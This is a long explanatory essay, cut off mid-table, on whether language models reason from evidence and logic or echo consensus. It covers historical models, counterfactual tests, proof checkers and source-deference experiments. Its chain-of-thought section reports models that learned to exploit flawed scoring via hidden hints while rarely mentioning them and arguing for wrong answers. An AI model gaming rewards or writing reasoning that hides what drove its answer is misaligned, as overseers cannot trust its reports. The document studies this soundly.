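Felin and Holweg imagined a model trained on everything written by 1633. Researchers have since built *historical models*, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. This lets them compare the prevailing opinions of a past age with what people found out later.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein discovered in 1915. A published proposal called the Einstein Test extends this idea to other breakthroughs. An AI system has to rediscover a known breakthrough and may ask for experiments, but the testers supply results only for experiments that were possible at the time of the original discovery.

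Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, thinks that language models can't make this kind of leap. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that Einstein had almost no data that conflicted with Newton's physics. Observations had confirmed it with great precision, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, on an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have done the same. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions.

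If he is right about the history, a model of 1911 that kept to Newton's theory would have been following the data available to it, and its failure would not show that it was repeating its training text. A model could in principle have detected a logical conflict, because gravity acts instantly at any distance in Newton's theory, while special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Still, a better test than general relativity of whether models follow evidence is a case where experiments had already contradicted the accepted theory.

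Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then trained it further on physics texts of the period and on conversations, and finally used reinforcement learning on physics puzzles. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes prompts that present evidence about the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay. The model has to work out why the physics in its training text can't account for that evidence. In the photoelectric effect, for example, light knocks electrons out of a metal, but dim blue light can do this when very bright red light can't. If light were only a wave, bright enough red light should work too. Einstein explained the effect by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets, or *quanta*.

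Hla reported glimpses of quantum ideas in some of the replies. He also compared the probabilities that the model gave to classical and quantum concepts, and the log-odds favoured the classical ones. Extra training on period physics books strengthened that preference. A model that followed the consensus in its training text would shift this way, since nearly everything in those books assumed classical physics. But the books also described many observations that classical physics explained well, so a model that weighed evidence would have shifted the same way. The replies to the puzzles are more informative, because the puzzles gave the model the observations that classical physics had trouble explaining.

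The glimpses are weak evidence too, for reasons that Hla partly gives himself. The replies were graded by another language model, which had been trained on text that covered quantum theory. If the grader rewards replies that sound a little like quantum theory, reinforcement learning will make such replies more common, whether or not GPT-1900 inferred them from the observations. GPT-1900 had also learned to converse from text that modern models wrote.

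### Later knowledge gets in

The other problem for GPT-1900 is *leakage*, where text from after the cutoff date ends up in the training material. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that his standard base model includes some post-1900 data, and he built a separate version without it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes the extra physics texts for the conversational version as pre-1905. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that energy comes in quanta, so books from the next four years could have given a model the idea it was supposed to discover.

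Levine and colleagues also had trouble keeping later text out of the training data for talkie, the largest historical model they knew of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They wrote software to find and remove documents that seemed too modern, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The full version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a library's records give the wrong date for a scanned book, or when an old text comes with a modern introduction or footnotes.

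Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to train talkie to hold a conversation, but they then used a current Claude model to judge its replies and added practice conversations with another Claude model. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version began replying in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

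Luo, Shinnick and colleagues took a stricter approach in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. When they trained it to answer questions, they limited every reply to words from a pre-1913 passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

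To measure leakage, the researchers asked several historical models about up to 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. A modern model marked a reply correct if it added something true to the description in the question. The table shows results for the conversational versions of three models on this test, and for their base versions on a set of the easier questions from a grade-school science test.

| Model | Parameters | Science questions correct | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
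|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column is less reassuring when read with the one before it, because a model that recalls only a fifth of the events it was meant to learn about will also fail to recall much of what leaked in. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and series that began before 1913. The library dated volumes by the year their series started, so the filter let in some from decades later. Luo and colleagues add that questions about events can't detect leaked values and attitudes. Leaked scientific ideas would be just as easy to miss.

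A second measurement, which doesn't depend on recall, is how improbable the description of an event is under each model. Luo and colleagues found that for historical models, this improbability began to rise around the cutoff date, while for a modern model of similar size to TypewriterLM, it stayed nearly flat across the whole period. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie using almost 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. The cutoffs therefore work on average, but one leaked paragraph may be enough for a model to produce a discovery.

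### What a small model's failure means

Leakage casts doubt on a historical model's successes. The model's failures are also hard to interpret because they may result from its small size. The science questions in the table usually offer four choices, so guessing would get about 25% right. On the harder questions from the same test, GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. A model that can barely do better than guessing at school science is unlikely to reconstruct quantum theory, whether or not it defers to authority. Qwen3-4B, a modern model only slightly larger than GPT-1900, answered 77.4% of the easier questions and 51.6% of the harder ones correctly.

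The amount and quality of the text account for part of this gap. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are about one twenty-third of the main training mix for Olmo 3. Levine and colleagues found that when conventional software converts scanned pages to text, its errors cut a model's learning efficiency to 30% of the level achieved with human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised it to 70%.

Part of the gap between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B also comes from the wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues chose everyday multiple-choice questions that needed no modern knowledge and had a Claude model rewrite some of them in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

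Levine and colleagues tried to control for these differences with a *modern twin*, a model with the same design as talkie and the same amount of training computation, but trained on web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on the standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

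Their most direct test of reasoning beyond the training text used computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They gave historical and modern models a few example Python programs, followed by a new problem, and counted the problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly but steadily with size. Their correct programs were all single simple lines or small changes to an example. For one problem, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

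The success is small, but no author before 1931 had written that line, so the model had to get it from the examples it was given. If larger historical models improve at this task but still ignore observations that contradict the physics of their day, their failures will be much more informative than GPT-1900's.

### Facts that appear only once

Large current models have contributed to new mathematics, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ask which features of a training text make discoveries possible. Their answer depends on *monofacts*, facts that occur exactly once in that text.

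The idea comes from an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20%. If she had seen every species many times, a new one would be unlikely. In the same way, the share of training documents containing a fact that appears only once estimates the chance that a further document would contain a fact not in the training text.

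In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proposed an explanation for why language models make things up. A model is *calibrated* if, roughly, the probabilities it gives to groups of statements match how often such statements occur. If 20% of a calibrated model's training documents contain facts that appear only once in the training text, the model must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. Under these assumptions, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods, so the model has almost no chance of producing a true statement it has not seen.

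Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the second assumption for a limited set of statements, which they call the *frontier*. These are unseen claims that the training text makes plausible without settling them, and each has a probability between α and β of being true. The remaining unseen statements are almost all false. Leaving out some small terms for sampling error, their two theorems say that

α(1 − ρ)(m − c) ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ β(m + c)

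Here m is the monofact rate, c is the calibration error, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If the monofact rate is 20%, calibration is perfect, frontier claims are between 20% and 50% likely to be true, and half of the unseen statements fall outside the frontier, then between 2% and 10% of what the model generates should be discoveries. With no monofacts, a calibrated model should discover almost nothing.

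The theory also sets an exchange rate between discoveries and false statements. If the frontier claims that a model generates have an average probability γ of being true, then

discoveries ÷ false statements on the frontier = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

At 50% the model produces one falsehood for each discovery, and at 20% it produces four. A model could improve the rate by generating only nearly certain claims, but these would add little to what people already know. Researchers can't easily estimate α and β, so the formulas are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

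Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on the November 2024 version of a materials database. They then tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. Each prompt listed the chemical elements, the desired properties and the crystal's geometry, with anything that revealed its composition removed. The model had to name the exact formula.

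In this study, a monofact was a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example. The team varied the share of monofacts from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new formulas when no training example was a monofact, 22.5% when half were, and 27.8% when all were.

In the second experiment, the models received a 200-letter DNA sequence and had to find the single edit that would produce a specified level of activity in three types of human cell. A training sequence counted as a monofact if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. Both models again made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose, whether they had one attempt or 16.

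Training sets with more monofacts are usually more varied, which could explain the results on its own. To check, the team built training sets of 10,000 materials that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, which rules out the number of combinations as the cause. However, the sets still differed in how evenly the materials were spread across those combinations. At a monofact rate of zero, each combination appeared twice. At the highest rate, 40%, 4,000 combinations appeared once and 1,000 appeared six times.

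The benefit disappeared when gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage materials data three or five times instead of once. Its calibration error then rose with the monofact rate, and discoveries stayed roughly flat. The theory predicts this weakening because a larger calibration error lowers the guaranteed minimum.

The predicted trade-off between discoveries and false statements appeared only under some conditions. On unseen materials from the November 2024 database, a higher monofact rate produced more discoveries and more false formulas. On the newer materials, 98 to 99% of the model's formulas were absent from its training data at every rate, so that share could hardly rise, and a higher rate produced more discoveries and fewer false formulas. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the materials, since the newer ones contained a noticeably different mix of elements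 and the theorem applies to new examples of the same kind as the training data.

A model that could only repeat the most common statement in its training text would have found none of these formulas. The success rate also depended on the data in the prompt, falling from 27.8% to 13.9% as the team removed the crystal geometry and then the desired properties, leaving only the elements. But there is no popular opinion about the formulas of unknown crystals, so the models never had to choose between the data and a consensus. The scoring was also generous in counting a single match in 16 attempts as a success. Given only the elements, the model proposed almost 14 different formulas per material on average, and the team needed the database to tell which of them, if any, was right.

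## Tests of logic

The crystal study by Uzunoglu and colleagues could not test whether a model follows logic when it conflicts with a popular answer. Researchers test this by changing a premise in a familiar problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A model should give the new answer if it works from the premises and the old one if it repeats what it has read most often.

### Familiar problems with a changed rule

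Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven tasks this way, each with a standard version and one or more altered versions. The simplest is two-digit addition. People normally write numbers in base 10, where each place is worth ten times the place to its right. In base 9 each place is worth nine times as much, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. Adding 27 and 62 in base 9 takes two steps:

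1. The right-hand digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. The left-hand digits and the carry, 2 + 6 + 1, also add up to nine, so write 0 and carry 1 again.

In base 9, 27 plus 62 is 100. The two numbers are 25 and 56 in base 10, and their sum is 81, which is written as 100 in base 9. The base-10 answer, 89, isn't a valid number in base 9, which has no digit 9. The method is the one children learn at school, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

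Other tasks used chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped, a guitar with a different tuning, or a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. A model might fail an altered task only because it misread the instruction, so the team also asked an easier question that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes after 8 in base 9.

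GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude model and Google's PaLM 2 all did substantially worse on the altered versions, with accuracy sometimes falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When asked to write programs that draw objects, GPT-3.5 produced valid code 99% of the time for upright objects but only 62% of the time for upside-down ones. GPT-4 usually passed the easier check, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain most of its failures.

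The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Familiarity would explain this pattern, since programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and the training text probably contains many more examples of them. Altered tasks may also be harder, but difficulty alone would not explain the pattern, because base 16 is much further from base 10 than bases 9 and 11 are, and it needs six extra digits while base 11 needs one.

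Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting. On most tasks the models still beat random guessing on the altered version, and a model that did well on the standard version usually did well on the altered one too. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the two versions on addition problems but didn't close it. The team didn't test people, but expects that they would also do worse on unfamiliar versions if they were rushed and not if they had plenty of time.

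### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

A smaller change is to keep the rules and replace only the names and numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) does this with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in each one 50 ways. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

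In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
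| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that models match patterns from their training text rather than reason formally. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on the typical new set, possibly because they had seen the originals in training.

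Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in 2025 that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong statistical test. The original score is based on only 100 problems, so chance affects it a lot. If o1-preview's true success rate were 92.7%, and all the problems were equally hard, it would still get 96 or more out of 100 right about 14% of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop from new names and numbers is not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The drop across most models doesn't establish the finding either, because they all took the same 100 problems. If those problems happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model would have done better on them.

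The losses in the last column are too large to be luck, but they have a more ordinary explanation than an inability to reason. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, and a pupil who had learned this might also subtract the five small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training text had a similar effect on the models. The error is still a failure of logic, and many models kept making it when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark.

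The table also shows that the result depends on the model. Two extra conditions more than halved Phi-3-mini's score but did not clearly change the score of o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write long reasoning before it answers. Similarly, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks such as decoding ciphers, though it still did best when the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

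Training on tasks with checkable answers doesn't remove the problem in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models with 7 and 3 billion parameters after reinforcement learning. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on problems whose premises contradicted what it had memorised, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written reasoning, the models fell back on the memorised facts. Both models are far smaller than current chatbots, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about the chatbots most people use.

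### Believable conclusions

Altered premises can also expose a mistake that psychologists have studied in people for decades. A *syllogism* is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Take these two premises:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

The premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people believe is false. They do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although people know this is true, because every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette without contradicting the premises.

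*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

In *Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind gave language models logic problems. Some problems agreed with common knowledge, some contradicted it, and some used nonsense words. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately when the logical answer was also believable. They might have learned this bias from training text written by people who have it. Training to predict text could also produce the bias directly, because true and familiar sentences are more probable than strange ones.

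Wu and colleagues measured the effect with a set of logic problems in everyday language. They first asked each model whether it believed each premise and conclusion. They then fitted a formula to predict whether the model would judge the logic correctly, which in simplified form is

log-odds of a correct judgement = a + b × (share of premises believed) + c × (1 if the correct judgement matches the model's belief about the conclusion, otherwise 0)

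For a purely logical reasoner, b and c would both be zero. Both tended to be positive for the four models, which did better when they believed the premises and when the logical answer matched their opinion of the conclusion. Problems with realistic premises might be easier to follow, so the team also rewrote premises to contradict common sense. The models did worse on those problems.

Belief bias is only an error when the question is whether a conclusion follows from the premises. When the question is whether the conclusion is true, using background knowledge is sensible. Suppose a seller argues that everything that calms nerve cells improves sleep, and that the supplement calms nerve cells, so it improves sleep. The argument is valid, but a model that knows about the failed trial should reject the conclusion and infer that one of the premises is false. A test of logic therefore has to tell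 the model to assume the premises. Many everyday questions don't make clear whether the user is asking if a conclusion follows or if it is true.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A language model can show its steps and still end with the familiar answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reprints several replies to the sum 66 + 50 in base 7. In one, the model sets out to add the numbers step by step and reaches 116, the ordinary base-10 sum. In another, it converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146, which is correct. Each step in the second reply is needed for the next, whereas the steps in the first may have had little influence on its answer.

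Researchers can test a model's reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this method in 2023. In one experiment, every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer. Models became more likely to choose "A" and wrote explanations that never mentioned the pattern.

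Anthropic, which makes Claude, applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The team used six kinds of hint, including an expert's endorsement and an answer hidden in what looked like the question's file data. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning on hard tasks raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

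A second experiment in the same study comes closer to showing that models write their reasoning to fit an answer. The team trained models on questions where flawed scoring rewarded a wrong option and a hint in the prompt revealed which one. The models learned to choose that option more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Some wrote long arguments that the wrong option was right.

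The hints in these tests give away the answer, so a model can use them without writing anything down. For that reason, the percentages don't measure how often written reasoning is made up in general. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took real calculation to use, and the models nearly always wrote the calculation out. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to affect the answer when the problem is too hard to solve without it.

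In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictory answers without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave plausible reasons each time. The team found a systematic pattern of such contradictions in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning switched on. The test only detects reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so a model that consistently repeated a popular mistake would pass.

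*RFEval* (2026) describes a test that inserts a passage arguing for a different answer into the model's reasoning. A grader then records which answer the passage supports and which each later part of the reply supports. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the model should either follow the inserted argument or visibly reject it. If it does neither and gives its original answer, the reasoning probably had little effect on that answer.

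A question about a sleep supplement looks more like one of Anthropic's multiple-choice questions than like METR's calculations. A model could reach the popular answer immediately and then write a paragraph about the evidence. A user might be able to detect this by changing the trial's figures and asking again, but not by reading the paragraph.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that models can reach conclusions without depending on opinion. A mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The checker accepts a valid proof even if every expert expected the opposite result.

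Tests of logic also need to check where a solution came from. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

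Bloom later helped to build a stricter test with the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. Bloom chose them as the most interesting and difficult ones left, and a human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without being told which is possible. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier, but not the internet.

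The checker, called Comparator, runs the submitted proof in isolation. It confirms that the proof proves exactly the right statement and adds no new assumptions, then checks every step from scratch. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. Google DeepMind's public collection supplied 50 of the statements, and an AI system wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

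OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls such breakthroughs real but still fairly uncommon.

Two of the five results went against what Erdős had expected. One concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, which has a smaller largest number. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set of n numbers can be, a problem he worked on in 1931. He conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In a set built by doubling, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that brought it down to about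 22%. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set goes below it.

The other result concerns colouring the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour. In some infinite networks, any finite piece would need only two colours if a few links were removed. The number of links to remove may grow with the size of the piece, but only very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are enough if the growth is slow enough. It succeeded in all six of its attempts, using what look like three different arguments.

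A model that could only repeat the prevailing view could not have produced these two disproofs. The other three results proved what people expected. One settled the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 with what Adamczewski and Bloom call a surprisingly short and elegant argument. None of the five proofs was in the training text, although many of the ideas they use may have been. Scientific American reports that the key step in another of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. That may make the work less original, but combining two proven results correctly still requires logical reasoning.

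Other people have since settled more of the conjectures, in some cases with AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's web page, 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026. Later models may be trained on these proofs, and a model that then solves one of the 17 might only be reproducing a proof from its training text.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A counterexample can be even easier to check than a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July 2026. The conjecture extends a simple fact about graphs. If a polynomial has the same nonzero slope everywhere, its graph is a straight line, such as y = 3x + 2, and another polynomial, x = (y − 2)/3, undoes it. With several variables, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. Under the conjecture, whenever this determinant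 is the same nonzero number everywhere, some set of polynomials undoes the original ones.

The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the conjecture in 1939. Here too, most of the effort had gone toward the opposite result, as academics had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture true, according to a report quoted by Human Progress. The report also notes that the counterexample takes only 216 characters to write.

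The counterexample is well verified. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean, and others published Lean versions on the same day. It is less clear how much of the work the model did. The announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that when developers don't publish the prompts behind such results, outsiders can't tell how much human insight guided the search.

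*One Tiny Map* (Aragon), an unconfirmed personal account, describes a chatbot that at first refused to believe that someone had found a counterexample to a famous conjecture. It replied that the problem was famously open and that claimed solutions to famous problems almost never hold up. Then it checked the counterexample itself. Its initial doubt was reasonable because most such claims fail. But once anyone has done the calculation, the conjecture's reputation no longer matters, and a model that kept citing that reputation would be following opinion over logic.

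### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. The exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability.

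That result is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians already believe, so it does not contradict expert opinion. It would still be a major advance if correct. The release also includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematical community had not confirmed these claims and the independent panel OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

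About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection had a computer-checkable version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said about half the results were published without full verification. Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. The checked proofs are strong evidence that the model can derive new results. The rest are claims that specialists still need to read, and some are hard to follow. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

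The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That verdict alone doesn't show whether the model found a flaw or repeated the usual, often justified scepticism about claims to have solved famous problems.

### Subjects without a checker

A checker confirms good answers and rejects bad ones. When Astra failed to settle a conjecture, it produced no accepted proof, so nobody mistook the failure for a discovery. If someone asked it 68 hard questions about medicine, with no checker to reject bad answers, it would probably answer all of them, and the good answers would be hard to tell from the bad ones.

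Even in mathematics, it is hard to tell good answers from bad without a checker. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof, which accepts proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to judge without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably right, but feedback from experts changed its mind about one it had been confident in. In the challenge's second round, 30 specialists had to review 39 submissions.

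Medicine and economics also depend on facts that reasoning alone cannot supply. Uzunoglu and colleagues describe a distinction that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala draw between *systematic* facts, which follow from rules, and *arbitrary* facts, which have to be learned from observation. Anyone who knows the rules can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison, but no rule gives the year a novel came out. The supplement's effect on sleep depends partly on rules of chemistry and biology, but nobody knows them well enough to derive the effect, so someone has to run a trial. A model could reason correctly from the herb's chemistry and still be wrong because one of its premises was false.

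Training also differs, because developers may have to rely on people's ratings where no checker exists. Even economists disagree, for example, about whether the same employment figures show that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Specialist raters would improve many answers, but they would reward agreeing with expert consensus more than weighing new data.

Some of the skill at logic should carry over to reading research. A model that can check a long proof can also work out the standard error of a trial, notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from a table, or find a contradiction between two parts of a paper. Developers can check these steps automatically and reward the model for getting them right, but they have no such check for how much to trust the trial, whether its patients resemble the person asking, or how to weigh it against an older study that found the opposite.

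## Experiments on who makes the claim

Few answers to questions about medicine or history can be checked automatically, so a model often has to rely on what other people say. Several teams have measured how much the speaker matters by attributing the same claim to different sources and recording how often the model accepts it. If a model changes its answer when the claim is attributed to nine experts but not when it is attributed to nine friends, the named source caused the difference, because the prompts are otherwise the same.

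### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions: 300 about short passages, 300 that take several steps of reasoning, and 300 moral judgements. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Each prompt included a statement that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers picked that answer at random, so it was right about half the time.

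The table shows how often the four models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had endorsed it. The second column gives the range of their error rates without advice, from the best model to the worst.

| Questions | No advice | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a passage | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgements | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

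On the passage questions, nine other models raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points, and nine experts raised it by about 25. Friends had roughly the same effect as other models. Larger groups had more influence, but the size of the group mattered less than whether its members were labeled as experts, friends or other models.

For Llama, the researchers could also measure the probabilities of its answers to the passage questions. When nine experts gave the same wrong answer, the odds of Llama choosing it rose by a factor of about 2,900 (a log-odds shift of 7.97), compared with about 40 for nine other models and about 10 for nine friends. Nine independent experts who are each right 70% of the time would justify a factor of about 2,050, so Llama's shift would be reasonable if it had no other evidence. But Llama also had the passage, and experts who had read the same passage could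 add very little for a reader who understood it.

In a second experiment, a person and another model disagreed. The four models changed their original answer on only about 7% of passage questions when the person was an expert and 4% when the person was a friend. Of these changes, 91.2% were towards the expert but only 39.8% towards the friend. The models therefore favoured human experts but not people in general.

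### From first-year student to physician

In *Trust Me, I'm an Expert*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the rank of the person endorsing an answer. They tested 11 open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, on one set of multiple-choice questions in algebra, one from law exams and two from medical exams. The endorser ranged from a high-school student to a professor in algebra, and from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel in law. This table gives the models' accuracy on one of the medical sets when the endorsed answer was wrong.

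| Model | No endorsement | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Certified physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
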